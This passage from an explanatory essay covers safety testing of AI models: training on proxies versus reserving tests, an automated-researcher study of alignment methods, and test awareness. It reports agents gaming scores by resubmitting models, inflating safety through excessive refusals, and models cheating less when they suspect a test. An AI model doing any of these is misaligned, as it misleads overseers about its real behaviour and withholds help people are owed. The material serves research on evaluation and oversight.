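and the way a developer trains affects every term on the right. Suppose that training on a proxy raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40% but makes aligned models only three times as likely to pass, instead of nine. The odds are then 2:3 × 3 = 2:1, or 67%, which beats the 50% from keeping the test in reserve. If the share rose only to 20%, the result would be 43%, and the reserve would be better.

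A weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour, so a proxy that would be useless at the end of training may still improve the model's behaviour at that stage. A developer who can afford only one large training run and reserves the test has an 82% chance of ending up with a rejected model. It therefore makes sense to train on some proxies and reserve others for testing, preferably ones that would fail for different reasons.

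Some evidence suggests that a proxy can work as a development target. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use and turned the observed failures into evaluations. It found that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. But OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and other safeguards, which makes it harder to tell how much the evaluations contributed.

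### Agents that search for alignment methods

A larger experiment from August 2026 separated the two roles. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The work took place in Anthropic's fellowship programme. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model with each method for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared their results.

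The benchmarks had three roles:

- Three to five safety benchmarks produced the score that the agents tried to raise.
- One held-out safety benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement carried over.
- Three capability benchmarks checked for damage to general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following.

The score on each benchmark is how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new model closes. If 1 is perfect, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so shares of 80%, 50% and 20% give 43%. A zero on any benchmark makes the overall score zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on the easiest benchmark alone.

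A separate program scored each model and returned only totals, so the agents never saw the test items. Before each training run, another language model checked the code for benchmark data and for text copied from stronger models.

The table shows the best result for each failure, as Chen and colleagues report it, and what the held-out benchmark contained.

| Failure | Share of the gap closed | Held-out benchmark |
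|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent that uses software tools |
| Giving in to jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people, with new occupations |
| Privacy violations | 57% | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
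| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games |
| Claims that a source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | 26% | Repeated pushback from a user |

These percentages are somewhat too high because each is the best of 44 to 221 noisy scores. In the held-out results, which don't have this bias, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.

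Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it a validation set. For the final test they used Petri, an automated audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and rated the worst response in each conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure and length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

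The agents' best methods also beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

### How far the gains carried over

The results were much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. In one run on hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measured the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other, where the model became less safe. Three other teams each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they hadn't optimised.

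These agents used the benchmark's score only to choose what to try next, without training on the benchmark or seeing its items. They still produced methods that worked on that benchmark but not on the underlying failure. So a safety test can lose much of its value through repeated selection, even if developers keep it out of the training loss. Using several different benchmarks greatly reduced the problem in this case.

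Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places on two leaderboards. Lower ratings are safer.

| Method | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. With only four methods for each failure, the audits can't show whether the gains stopped there or became too small to detect.

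The capability check was loose because it rejected a method only if the new model's 95% interval lay entirely below the old model's. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 70%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a method could lower accuracy by up to about 12 points and still pass. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. None of these drops was large enough to fail the check, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

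Agents could also make a model look safer by having it refuse more requests. In a week-long run on a model of 32 billion parameters, the agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, and the developers rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100, while a rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusals. Without that check, the search would have chosen a model that looked safer but was less helpful.

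In a further run, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the search optimised the Petri score directly, so the 65% is only a validation score.

The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, although Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

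The experiment covers only failures that existing benchmarks or audits can measure, so it can't show what agents would do about a failure that nobody has thought to test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes test results a less reliable guide to their later behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) about its tests of unreleased models, reports more broadly that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

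A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of conversations, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

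*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the result tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task.

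Keeping a test in reserve would lose much of its benefit if half of all misaligned models recognised the test and passed, instead of a tenth. A model that passed would then have only a 17% chance of being aligned. A second test would hardly help if the same models recognised it too.

Models can also do worse in safety tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found this for all six models they compared in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. The sentence that peralice added also described what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may be compatible. A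 model that wrongly guesses the purpose of a test may fail it and still behave safely in use, and a developer who relied on the test result would discard the better model.
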